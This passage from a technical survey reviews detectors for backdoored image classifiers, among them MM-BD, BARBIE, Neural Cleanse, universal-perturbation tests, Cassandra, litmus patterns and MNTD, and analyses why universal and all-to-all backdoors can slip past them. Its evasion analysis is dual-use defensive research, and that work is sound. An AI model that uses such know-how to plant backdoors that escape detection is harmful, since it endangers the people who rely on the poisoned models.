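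### Measuring confidence instead of trigger size

MM-BD does not try to recover the trigger. For each class $c$, it searches for the picture, however meaningless, that the model assigns to $c$ most emphatically. Let $g_c(x)$ be the network's raw score for class $c$ before it converts the scores into probabilities. The maximum margin of the class is

$$r_c = \max_x \left[ g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \right]$$

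The search starts from random pixels and needs no clean pictures. Wang, Xiang and colleagues reason that photographs of birds vary a lot, while a trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image. The network therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target class's score and lowers the others. MM-BD does not require knowing whether the trigger is a patch, a blend or something else.

They illustrate this with a linear model, where $g_c(x) = w_c \cdot x$. Suppose that training gives every picture a margin of at least $\tau$ for its label. A clean picture $x$ of class $s$ then satisfies $(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \geq \tau$. With the trigger $v$ added and the label changed to $t$, it satisfies $(w_t - w_s)\cdot(x+v) \geq \tau$. Adding the two inequalities gives

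$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \geq 2\tau$$

The trigger alone favours the target over the source class by at least twice the margin that training guarantees for an ordinary picture.

To decide whether the largest margin $r_{\max}$ is suspicious, MM-BD fits a distribution $H_0$ to the margins of all the other classes. With $K$ classes, it computes

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

and reports a backdoor if $p$ is below 0.05. In a clean model, $p$ should be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10 models with one target class, MM-BD detected between 77% and 100% of the backdoors, depending on the trigger and the number of source classes, and flagged 13% of the clean models.

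The calculation leaves out only the class with the largest margin. In a universal backdoor, the linear argument applies to every target, so all the margins should rise together and $H_0$ describes attacked classes. MM-BD can still succeed if the network has learned one trigger much better than the rest, but there is no general reason to expect it to.

The linear argument fails for an all-to-all backdoor. The same $v$ would have to favour 1 over 0 by $2\tau$, 2 over 1 by $2\tau$, and so on round to 0 over 9. Summed over the ten steps, this means $v$ would have to favour 0 over itself by $20\tau$, which is impossible. A linear model therefore cannot learn such a backdoor with one added pattern, but a deep network can, because the trigger's effect can depend on the picture. In that case the argument gives no reason to expect an unusual margin in any class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues themselves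 mention all-to-all attacks as a way to evade defences that assume a single target.

Lin and colleagues ran MM-BD on three ImageNet-1K models that contained their universal backdoor, IU. The p-values were 0.0751 at a poisoning rate of 0.16%, 0.1196 at 0.39% and 0.1286 at 0.62%. All are above 0.05, so MM-BD classified all three models as clean.

The three backdoors were missed only narrowly, though. If the p-values were distributed as the theory requires, three independent clean models would all score below 0.13 only about twice in a thousand tries. A threshold of 0.15 would have caught all three backdoors, but would also flag about 15% of clean models. That threshold is chosen in hindsight, and the paper lists no p-value for a clean ImageNet model, which might score just as low.

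The rise in the p-value with the amount of poison is also odd. With a single target, more poison should make the attacked class stand out more, as it did in a small demonstration by Wang, Xiang and colleagues. More poison may have given more classes a working trigger and so made the margins more alike, but three models are too few to tell.

In *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested only backdoors with one target class, so despite the title, their results are not evidence about backdoors that target every class.

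### Taking the reference from clean models

When every class in a model is attacked, there is no clean class to use as a baseline, but a defender can compare the model with clean ones instead. BARBIE, which Hanlei Zhang and others presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, measures how well classes separate in the latent representation. It uses clean models to set limits and counts how often the suspect model violates them.

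In principle, this avoids the failure in the invented example, where ten masks of about 20 look normal beside one another but would stand out beside a clean model's masks of about 100. BARBIE doesn't measure mask size, so the same holds for it only if a universal backdoor changes how classes separate. An all-to-all backdoor would also have to affect that separation for BARBIE to detect it.

Lin and colleagues tested BARBIE on the same three IU models. It counted 2, 3 and 4 violations as the poisoning rate rose, all below the limit of 5 for reporting a backdoor, so all three models passed. They mention that they had only a few clean models when they chose the settings. A defender with more clean models would have a better picture of how much they differ, and might have set tighter or looser limits. The paper also gives no violation count for a clean model, so readers can't tell whether 4 is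 a normal count or whether BARBIE came close to detecting the backdoor. The test is therefore weak evidence that universal backdoors evade BARBIE in general.

Both Xiang and colleagues and Wang, Xiang and colleagues rule out clean reference models in their own work, because a defender who has a clean model for the same task could simply use it. This objection to using reference models is weaker if her clean models are less accurate than the one she wants to check, which is a likely reason for downloading a model.

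### The cost of a thousand classes

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the 1,283-class face recogniser, or 5.2 hours in total on one GPU of the time. For a larger network with 2,622 classes and larger images, a full search took up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per class. At that rate, searching ImageNet-1K's thousand classes would take about six and a half days.

To shorten the search, Wang, Yao and colleagues ranked the classes by mask size after a few steps, then finished the search only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and for 100 random classes, used for comparison. This cut the search time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. The saving depends on the attacker having chosen few targets, because if every class has a trigger, so do the 100 random classes.

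MM-BD is much faster than Neural Cleanse. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, MM-BD took 503 seconds, while Neural Cleanse took 11,227 seconds on the same hardware. At that rate, MM-BD would take about 42 minutes for a thousand classes, though the larger images in ImageNet-1K would add to that.

Searching every pair of classes takes far longer, because a thousand classes make 999,000 ordered pairs. At 14.6 seconds each, one processor would need 169 days, and at nine minutes each it would need more than 17 years. These are rough upper estimates, since a pair search uses pictures from only one class and modern processors are faster. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the extra computation from a factor of $N$, the number of classes, to a factor of $\log N$, but they leave the evaluation to later work. For the older detector PT-RED, Wang, Xiang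 and colleagues replaced pair searches with one search per target class on all their datasets with more than ten classes.

UMD must then compare the pairs with one another. The traffic-sign dataset, the largest in its main experiments, has 43 classes and 1,806 pairs, which give about 3.3 million transferability values. A thousand classes would give 999,000 pairs and nearly a trillion values. The defender can read many of these values from the same model output, but she would still have to add each pair's trigger to pictures from every class. With ten pictures per class, that is about ten billion runs of the network, after the search for the triggers.

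## Detecting a backdoored model from its universal adversarial perturbations

Trigger inversion requires a separate search for every class or pair of classes, and it usually requires some classes to be clean. Universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) could remove both requirements. A defender can compute one UAP for the whole model without choosing a target class, then compare it with the UAPs of models she knows are clean. However, several UAP-based detectors compare the classes of a single model instead, so they have the same weakness as Neural Cleanse against a universal backdoor.

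### How to compute a universal perturbation

Let $k(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to picture $x$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of natural pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues look for a perturbation $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left(k(x+v) \neq k(x)\right) \geq 1-\delta$$

The first condition limits the perturbation's size. With $p=\infty$, the norm $\|v\|_p$ is the largest change to any pixel value. With $p=2$ it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and with $p=1$ it is the sum of the absolute changes. The second condition sets the fooling rate, the share of images whose label must change. If $\delta$ is 0.2, at least 80% of the labels must change, but they can change to any other class. A targeted UAP must meet a stricter condition, because most images must end up in one chosen class.

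The algorithm starts with $v=0$ and goes through a set of clean pictures one at a time. If adding $v$ doesn't change a picture's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that takes the picture across the nearest decision boundary, where the classifier switches to another label, and adds that change to $v$. Whenever $v$ exceeds the limit $\xi$, the algorithm replaces it with the closest perturbation within the limit. It repeats the pass until the fooling rate on the set is high enough.

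Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran this on six clean ImageNet networks and let no pixel value change by more than 10 out of 255. The resulting UAPs fooled the networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 pictures that the algorithm had not used. The researchers computed each of these UAPs from 10,000 pictures, but 500 were enough to fool the GoogLeNet network on more than 30% of new pictures. Smaller tasks need fewer pictures. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used 300 clean pictures for classifiers with 10 or 43 classes.

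The algorithm stops at the first perturbation that works, which may not be the smallest. Its result also depends on the order of the images. Five UAPs for GoogLeNet, each computed with the images in a different order, were almost at right angles to one another. A detector that compares perturbation sizes should therefore minimise the perturbation explicitly or average over several runs.

### When a backdoor makes the perturbation smaller

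A backdoor trigger has much the same effect as a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP). *Universal Soldier* starts from the observation that a backdoored model misclassifies most pictures under a smaller perturbation than a clean model does. The usual explanation is that the backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the target class, and the search for a UAP finds it. According to *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020), a trigger moves all pictures in the same direction by the same distance, while an ordinary adversarial perturbation moves each picture across the decision boundary along its own path.

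This gives an upper limit. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger of norm $\tau$ and it changes at least a share $1-\delta$ of the labels. The trigger then meets the definition of a UAP, so the smallest UAP satisfies

$$\|v_{\min}\|_p \leq \tau$$

The limit is useful to a defender only if $\tau$ is smaller than the perturbation that a clean model would need anyway. For universal backdoors, that is often doubtful. The peak signal-to-noise ratios of three universal attacks can be converted into a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value, $255/10^{\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$:

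| Universal trigger | Signal-to-noise ratio | Typical change, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Blended codes | about 19 dB | 29 |
| IU, default setting | 30 dB | 8 |
| SFIBA | about 40 dB | 3 |

The UAPs that fooled the six clean ImageNet networks had a typical change of at most 10. The blended trigger is nearly three times as strong, so a model backdoored with it need not have an unusually small UAP. IU's trigger is about as strong as a clean network's UAP, and only SFIBA's is clearly weaker. This comparison slightly understates how well detection could work, because the clean networks' UAPs only had to cause some error, and pushing images into a chosen class normally takes a stronger perturbation. A backdoored model may also respond to a weaker version of the trigger than the one the attacker used.

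*BackWeak* (2025) examines the same overlap from the attacker's side by testing how far the triggers of earlier attacks act as adversarial perturbations even without a backdoor. If a trigger already fools clean models, the backdoor adds less of a shortcut for a detector to find.

The choice of norm matters too. Take a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. One trigger changes a four-by-four patch by 128, and another changes the whole picture by 8:

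| Measure of size | Patch | Whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change ($p=\infty$) | 128 | 8 |
| Root of summed squares ($p=2$) | 887 | 443 |
| Total change ($p=1$) | 6,144 | 24,576 |

The patch is sixteen times as large as the faint trigger by the first measure but a quarter as large by the last. A defender who limits the largest change to 10 can't recover the patch.

Wang, Shi and colleagues saw this effect in CIFAR-10 models with a patch or blended trigger. When they allowed pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 in a square at the bottom right of the image, the blended backdoors became easy to detect once the square was larger than 16 by 16, but the patch backdoors hardly stood out at any size. When they shrank the square to 2 by 2 and gradually raised the limit to 64, the patch backdoors began to respond, while the blended ones mostly did not.

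### Comparing the classes of one model

*Universal Soldier* (USB) combines a UAP with the trigger search of Neural Cleanse. For each class, the defender computes a targeted UAP from clean pictures, then uses an optimiser to refine it into a small trigger. A search that starts from random values can settle on a natural feature of the class, such as a bird's beak, whereas a targeted UAP already moves many different pictures into the class. The defender suspects a class if its refined trigger is much smaller than those of the other classes.

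Even with the better starting point, the method can still miss backdoors with many target classes. As with Neural Cleanse, the triggers it recovers can all be small for a universal backdoor, or all be of ordinary size for an all-to-all backdoor, so no class is an outlier.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2024) also build a detector on targeted UAPs in *Detection of backdoor attacks using targeted universal adversarial perturbations*. If such a perturbation has to work on images from every class, it is a poor match for an all-to-all trigger.

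Finding a separate targeted perturbation for each pair of source and target classes avoids that problem. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) demonstrates two detectors that compare these pairs. For imperceptible triggers, the defender finds a perturbation for every pair and looks for unusually small ones, using the reciprocal of the norm as the test statistic. For visible triggers, the defender restricts the pattern to a small area and measures the share of images it can cause to be misclassified, which is usually much higher for an attacked pair. As with UMD, these comparisons can reveal an all-to-all backdoor, but a universal backdoor leaves no clean pairs to compare against.

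The adaptive adversarial probe, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, computes a separate perturbation for each picture and records the wrong labels that result, without trying to build a trigger. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) notes that separate perturbations can often be smaller than universal ones. With changes of up to 8 out of 255, the wrong labels from a backdoored CIFAR-10 model were heavily skewed towards the target class, while those from a clean model showed no such skew. At 32 out of 255, the attack was too strong to be informative, because nearly every picture changed label in both models.

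The probe therefore has to keep its strength within a useful range while it tries different trigger shapes:

1. It perturbs the whole picture by at most 4 out of 255 and records the share of pictures that change label.
2. It keeps the half of the pixels to which the model's output is most sensitive.
3. It raises the limit on the change until about the same share of pictures changes label as at the start.
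4. It repeats the last two steps until less than 3% of the picture remains.

At each stage, the method checks whether one class stands out in the model's outputs and reports a backdoor as soon as one does. The early stages are suited to detecting blended triggers, and the late stages to detecting patches.

Wang, Shi and colleagues trained 60 backdoored models for each trigger and dataset, all with a single target class and 10% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the detection rates of the probe and of Neural Cleanse (NC):

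| Trigger | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-10, NC | Tiny-ImageNet, probe | Tiny-ImageNet, NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 96.7% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Large patch | 93.3% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 18.3% |
| Blend, more transparent | 98.3% | 58.3% | 98.3% | 80.0% |
| Blend, less transparent | 98.3% | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 90.0% | 86.7% | 78.3% | 71.7% |
| Different trigger for each picture | 36.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
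| Average | 85.6% | 70.8% | 68.6% | 56.1% |

These figures are almost certainly the share of backdoored models that each method flagged, although the paper calls them accuracy. An accuracy of 13.3% over equal numbers of clean and backdoored models would be impossible with the AUROC of 0.69 that the paper reports for the same test. The false alarm rate at the chosen thresholds is therefore unknown. For German traffic signs, the probe averaged 92.3% and Neural Cleanse 80.6%.

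The probe's advantage is greatest for transparent blends and large patches, and universal attacks on ImageNet-1K use blended triggers. But it works only if the misclassified pictures concentrate in one class. In an all-to-all model, perturbations that activate the backdoor make the model label 3s as 4s and 4s as 5s, so every class gains about as many pictures as it loses. In a universal model, the backdoor can send each picture to any other class. One class might attract more pictures than the rest because the network learned its trigger better, but an attacker who wants to avoid detection has no reason to leave that imbalance.

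More than one paper supports the finding that a backdoored model's adversarial perturbations push images towards the target class. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites an earlier defence that relies on this effect, and examines the link between perturbations and backdoors in vision transformers by tracking how each adversarial perturbation changes the values in every layer.

### Learning from the perturbations of many models

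Comparing a model's UAPs with those of other models does not require most of its classes to be clean. In *Cassandra*, Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their UAPs. For each model, they computed one UAP with a limit on its L∞ norm and one with a limit on its L2 norm. They aimed for a fooling rate of 80% and did not set a target class.

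Cassandra takes three kinds of information from each UAP. One image network processes the whole perturbation as a picture. A second network processes only the 50-by-50 window with the most energy, where a patch trigger might leave a trace. The third input is a number that the paper calls attack difficulty:

$$\gamma = \frac{E}{S}$$

$E$ is the total change ($p=1$) and $S$ is the fooling rate. A perturbation with a total change of 1,000 has a difficulty of 1,250 if it fools the model on 80% of the pictures and about 1,053 if it fools the model on 95%. Backdoored models should have lower difficulties. The final layer combines these inputs into a probability that the model has a backdoor, and Cassandra averages the probabilities from ten batches of clean pictures.

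Zhang and colleagues tested it on small digit classifiers of their own and on two collections from TrojAI, whose models classify artificial traffic signs:

| Models | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers | 94.4% | 76.6% |
| TrojAI, 200 models | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| TrojAI, 1,000 models | 92.0% | 74.0% |

These accuracies are the share of all models, clean and backdoored, that were classified correctly. On TrojAI's hidden test set for the smaller collection, Cassandra had an AUROC of 0.983, the best on the leaderboard in June 2020.

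These results depended on more than size. On the 200 models, a single perturbation computed from all the clean data and processed as an image gave an accuracy of 77.5%. Adding attack difficulty raised this to 82.5%, using ten batches raised it to 90.0%, and adding the second type of UAP raised it to 92.5%. Much of the gain came from averaging over several UAPs, as one would expect if single runs of the algorithm vary widely.

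Using UAPs without a target class helps against all-to-all backdoors. A trigger that makes the model classify each digit as the next one changes every label, so it counts as a UAP even though it would not work as a targeted one. The upper limit on the size of the smallest UAP therefore applies to all-to-all models as well as all-to-one models. It also applies to universal models, because each of the ten triggers changes about 90% of the labels.

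It is much less certain whether this works in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained 900 digit classifiers, of which 300 were clean, 300 had an "any-to-one" backdoor and 300 had an "any-to-any" backdoor. They counted an any-to-any attack as successful if the trigger led to any incorrect label, so the category could cover all-to-all or untargeted backdoors. Their largest test on digit classifiers used only 600 of the models, 480 for training and 120 for testing. They do not report how many of these were any-to-any or give a separate detection rate for them.

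If a third of the test models were any-to-any, as in the full collection, Cassandra's 94.4% accuracy means it misjudged at most about 17% of them. But the 600 models could instead have been the 300 clean ones and the 300 with one target, in which case none would have been any-to-any. This is still the closest thing to a multi-target test in the papers on Cassandra, the adaptive probe and UAP-based input screening, though it includes no universal backdoor.

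Cassandra's second stage identifies the target class. It computes a quick targeted perturbation for each class and looks for an outlier in attack difficulty. This stage returns to comparing classes within one model. Zhang and colleagues evaluated it only on any-to-one backdoors, where it identified the right class in 90.0% of the digit classifiers. A universal backdoor would have no single target class, so the lack of an outlier at this stage would not be a sign that the first stage was wrong.

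A trained detector may also fail to recognise a kind of backdoor that its training models lacked. Zhang and colleagues tested this for the shape of the trigger by training Cassandra on one of two trigger types and testing it on the other. It was still 90.0% accurate in one direction and 91.7% in the other. Zhang and colleagues also claim in the abstract that Cassandra works regardless of training data and architecture, but in the reported tests the training and test models came from the same collections, so the results do not show how it would handle a new task or a new kind of network.

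### How much clean models differ

A new architecture is a serious problem for the defender because clean models vary widely in how easily a UAP fools them. On clean ImageNet networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured fooling rates of 93.7% for VGG-F and 77.8% for VGG-19, with the same limit on the largest change to any pixel. If the two perturbations had the same total change, VGG-F's attack difficulty would be 17% lower. A defender with only VGG-19 models for reference could mistake that difference for a backdoor.

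The baseline also depends on the dataset. Wang, Shi and colleagues set their probe's threshold for the anomaly index at 3.5 on CIFAR-10, 6.5 on traffic signs and 10 on Tiny-ImageNet. Applying the CIFAR-10 threshold to a Tiny-ImageNet model might produce many false alarms, and a defender with a new dataset would need clean models to choose a threshold. So the probe also depends on outside references, although it is meant to compare classes within one model.

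Adversarial training can change the baseline further. It adds perturbed pictures with their correct labels to the training data, so that the model learns to resist them. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) found that UAPs had to become clearly visible before they could fool a model trained this way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for only five more passes on data that included UAPs, and the fooling rate of a newly computed UAP fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, a drop about as large as the gap between VGG-F and VGG-19.

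Adversarial training may not make a model more robust to every kind of trigger. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021), two standard forms of it made Tiny-ImageNet models noticeably more robust to universal perturbations spread over the image, but not to universal patches. A defender would therefore have to match their reference models separately for each type of perturbation they use.

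If only the reference models had adversarial training, a clean suspect model will look backdoored. If only the suspect had it, a visible trigger may leave its UAPs no smaller than those of the references. If both had it, the test could become more sensitive than usual, because the clean references need larger perturbations while the trigger of a working backdoor still sets an upper limit on the suspect's smallest UAP. A faint trigger would then stand out more.

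Comparing classes within one model keeps architecture and training constant, but the classes themselves differ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a clean GoogLeNet assigned most images perturbed by a UAP to a few dominant labels, even though nobody had chosen those labels as targets. They suggest that these labels are easy to reach because they occupy large regions of the space of possible images. A defender who looked only at the labels could mistake one of them for an attacker's target.

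Newer work has not removed this problem. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out that, in a backdoored model, an untouched class with strong natural features can score as high as the real target. The UAPs that still fooled the hardened models of Mummadi and colleagues give an idea of what such features look like, as they showed patterns of the attacker's target scene.

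A more basic objection is that, without assumptions about the training data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of that data, as Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. Their method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature. Their result concerns poisoned datasets, but a UAP-based detector relies on a similar assumption, that a backdoor can change the model's prediction with a smaller perturbation than any natural feature can. A universal backdoor on a thousand classes makes both assumptions less plausible, because each trigger appears in very few images and the many triggers cannot all be the strongest feature.

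### Adding the perturbation to an incoming picture

Xue and colleagues use a UAP to test pictures instead of models. They compute the UAP from the suspect model, add it to an incoming picture and check whether the label changes. The UAP should change the label of a clean picture, but a picture with a trigger should keep the attacker's label because the trigger still determines the model's output. The defender therefore suspects any picture whose label stays the same. The test needs only two runs of the network per picture, with no other classes or clean models for comparison.

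They tested this on 2,000 triggered and 2,000 clean pictures for each of three datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 99.6% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 99.9% | 1.2% |

STRIP caught 63.4%, 96.3% and 74.0% of the triggered pictures. The triggers in this comparison were fairly faint. Xue and colleagues argue that STRIP can destroy a faint trigger by blending in a whole second picture, while adding a small UAP hardly affects the trigger. Their method also caught 96.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures when the trigger was 80% transparent.

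A perturbation computed for each picture works less well. Across three standard methods for computing one, the detection rate fell as low as 65.2%. This is because the perturbation has to change the picture's current label, which in a triggered picture comes from the trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* describes earlier work which found that attacking a triggered picture often restores its original class, but takes substantially more steps than attacking a clean one. A defence can use the number of steps as a warning sign instead.

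The false positive rate in Xue's test is the share of clean pictures whose label the UAP fails to change. The test would therefore flag many clean images if it were used to clean a training set, as Xue and colleagues also propose. If 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, then at the rates in the table the test would flag nearly all of the 100 and about 5,080 clean images. On ImageNet, the UAP for ResNet-152 left the label of 16% of clean pictures unchanged, which would mean flagging roughly 205,000 clean images in ImageNet-1K. Since about a tenth of clean CIFAR-10 pictures keep their label, one flagged picture is weak evidence that the model has a backdoor, although Xue and colleagues treat it as proof.

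The false positive rates, close to 10% with ten classes and much lower with 43, are also a clue to how the method works. They would be expected if the UAP exploited the backdoor's shortcut and sent nearly every picture to the target class. The only clean pictures to keep their label would then be those already in the target class, about a tenth of the total with ten classes. Xue and colleagues do not report which clean pictures their method flagged, so this explanation is a guess, but it matters for backdoors with many targets.

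If the guess is right, the UAP and the trigger in an all-to-one model push a picture towards the same class, so the label can easily stay the same. In a universal model, they may push towards different classes. Suppose the UAP has found the shortcut to 2, and the attacker submits a picture with the trigger for 7. Adding the UAP gives the picture something like two triggers. The test catches the picture if the model still classifies it as a 7, but passes it as clean if the label changes to 2. The risk of missing a backdoored picture may be greater with coded triggers, since the UAP could disturb parts of the code that separate similar classes.

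A UAP from a separate clean model would not contain the backdoor's shortcut, but it would fool the backdoored model on fewer pictures. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the UAP for VGG-19 on five other networks, the fooling rate was between 53.6% and 73.5%. A screen that flags pictures whose predicted label the UAP doesn't change would therefore wrongly flag between 26% and 46% of clean pictures.

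An all-to-all backdoor could evade the test in another way, because the attacker's label depends on what the model recognises in the picture. For example, the model classifies a 3 with the trigger as a 4. If the UAP makes the model treat the 3 as an 8, the trigger turns the label into a 9, and the picture passes because its label has changed. The test would work better if the UAP resembled the trigger, since the picture would then carry the trigger twice and might stay a 4.

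Xue and colleagues report results only for attacks with one target class, so their detection rates of over 99% do not show whether detection works in any of these cases. The multi-target attack One-to-N, which three of them had helped to develop, would have been a natural first test of whether a UAP leaves competing triggers intact.

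## Testing a model with universal litmus patterns

To test models with a UAP, a defender has to compute a new perturbation for each one. Kolouri and colleagues do the slow optimisation in advance, using a large pool of clean and backdoored models to optimise a few test images, called universal litmus patterns, together with a small classifier. To test a new model, the defender runs these images through it and passes the outputs to the classifier. Unlike a UAP, a litmus pattern is given to the model without being added to a photograph.

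Like Cassandra, the test doesn't need any class of the suspect model to be clean, but its classifier has to detect kinds of backdoor that were absent from the models it was trained on.

### Optimising the patterns and the classifier together

Let the pool consist of models $f_1,\dots,f_N$, with $c_n=1$ if model $n$ has a backdoor and $c_n=0$ if it is clean. The defender wants $M$ images $z_1,\dots,z_M$ and a classifier $h$. For each image, a model returns one raw score per class, and the method joins all the scores from model $n$ into a single list $v_n$. An optimiser then solves

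$$\min_{z_1,\dots,z_M,\,h}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(h(v_n),\,c_n\big)+\lambda\,\big(R(z_1)+\dots+R(z_M)\big)$$

A traffic-sign model with 43 classes produces $43\times 10=430$ scores for ten patterns. The classifier $h$ multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the model has a backdoor. Kolouri and colleagues also tried keeping only the highest or the average score per class, but this worked no better.

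The optimiser adjusts the pixels and the classifier's weights together and leaves the pool models unchanged. The defender needs full access to the pool models to calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's error. From the suspect model, the defender needs only the raw scores, but a web service that returns just a label would not provide them.

Most of the adjustable values are pixel values. Ten colour patterns of 32 by 32 pixels contain 30,720 of them, while the classifier for a ten-class task has only 100 inputs. The optimiser learns from about a thousand models, so it could easily find patterns that work only on those models. The method has two safeguards against this.

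One safeguard is the term $R$, the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 0, 100, 100 has a total variation of 100, while 0, 100, 0, 100 has 300. The penalty therefore favours smooth patterns over noisy ones, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The other safeguard is dropout, which switches off random units in the pool models during optimisation. Each model then behaves like many slightly different models, so the patterns can't depend on the quirks of one network.

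### Results on four datasets

Kolouri and colleagues say they trained about 2,000 models per dataset, half of them with backdoors. Their detailed counts are 1,800 for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10, 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, and 2,000 for each of two network designs on German traffic signs. They used 20 small patch triggers, 7 by 7 pixels for Tiny-ImageNet and 5 by 5 for the other datasets. They put ten of the triggers in the training models and the other ten in the test models.

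For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the models' outputs for random noise images. The table gives the AUROC of each method, with a variant of Neural Cleanse in the last column:

| Models | 1 noise image | 10 noise images | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns | Neural Cleanse variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
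| Traffic signs, VGG design | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet design | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 | not run |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | not run |

Outside MNIST, noise images did little better than guessing, so optimising the patterns matters. On MNIST, a single noise image gave an AUROC of 0.94, but those backdoors were unusually strong, with one poisoned image for every two clean ones. When the researchers reduced the ratio to 1%, detection fell to almost 60% with noise images but stayed above 95% with five litmus patterns.

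The near-perfect scores also come from the easier tests. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the researchers describe holding out only the triggers, while the test models for traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet had both new triggers and new pairs of source and target class.

Detection was less accurate when the trigger size differed between the training and test models. With five patterns on traffic-sign models, the AUROC was 0.83 when the training models had 7-by-7 triggers and the test models had 5-by-5 ones, and 0.80 the other way round. When the sizes matched, it was 0.88 or 0.96, depending on the network design. The patterns also worked on networks with randomly varied depth and width, but lost some sensitivity when the researchers moved them between the VGG and ResNet families.

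Testing one traffic-sign model took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 30 minutes for the Neural Cleanse variant. Unlike the original, this variant searches every pair of source and target classes, is given the size of the trigger, drops the penalty on the mask, and scores a model by its most successful pair. With 43 classes it has to run 1,806 searches, which accounts for much of the gap in speed. Because of these differences, the AUROCs in the last column don't indicate how well the original Neural Cleanse would have done.

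### One source class and one target class

Every backdoored model in the study mapped one source class to one target class, so the paper includes no tests on all-to-all or universal backdoors.

The patterns might work on an all-to-all backdoor. On ten digits, such a backdoor amounts to ten one-to-one rules that share a trigger, and each backdoored model in the pool has one such rule. Kolouri and colleagues suspect that each litmus pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, and that a backdoored network responds to the parts that resemble its own trigger. If so, an all-to-all model should respond too.

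The classifier might still misclassify that response. It combines all the scores into one weighted sum, so changes in different classes' scores can add up or cancel out. In a one-to-one model, the trigger mainly raises one class's score. In an all-to-all or universal model, parts of the same pattern may raise some classes' scores and lower others, and the classifier has had no examples to learn the right weights from.

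The universal attacks on ImageNet-1K also differ from the pool in trigger size and poisoning rate. The blended and IU triggers cover the whole picture, and the attackers poisoned as little as 0.16% of the training images. The lowest poisoning rate in the litmus study was 1%, used only on MNIST.

### Training on randomly chosen attacks

One remedy is a more varied pool. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, describe a very similar detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). It also optimises ten inputs together with a classifier, in this case a two-layer neural network. To make the backdoored models for the pool, it draws the settings of each attack at random:

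$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\big((1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha x\big)$$

The mask $m$ and the pattern $t$ mean the same as in Neural Cleanse, and $\alpha$ is the trigger's transparency. A small opaque mask gives a patch, and a mask over the whole picture gives a blend. The defender also draws a random target class and a poisoning rate between 5% and 50%.

Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models per task in this way. All the backdoors had a single target. They then tested the detector on kinds of attack that the pool lacked:

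| Backdoor in the tested models | In the pool? | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, one target | Yes | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| Blend, one target | Yes | 1.000 | 0.955 |
| Five large shapes, one target | No | 0.967 to 0.999 | 0.894 to 0.976 |
| All-to-all | No | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Planted in a finished model without its training data | No | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Dormant until the user fine-tunes the model | No | 0.991 | 0.928 |

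The all-to-all result is the best evidence that this type of detector can detect backdoors that have many target classes. The original form of Neural Cleanse, tested on the same models, scored 0.51 and 0.52. On CIFAR-10, MNTD did better on all-to-all backdoors than on the single-target ones it was trained on, perhaps because an all-to-all backdoor affects every class.

However, the test changed little besides the labels. The triggers were small patches like those in the pool, and the CIFAR-10 models had the same poisoning settings. Xu and colleagues did not test a universal backdoor. With ten classes, such a backdoor might be easy to detect, since it resembles ten of the pool's single-target backdoors in one network. The resemblance is much weaker with coded triggers and two poisoned images per class.

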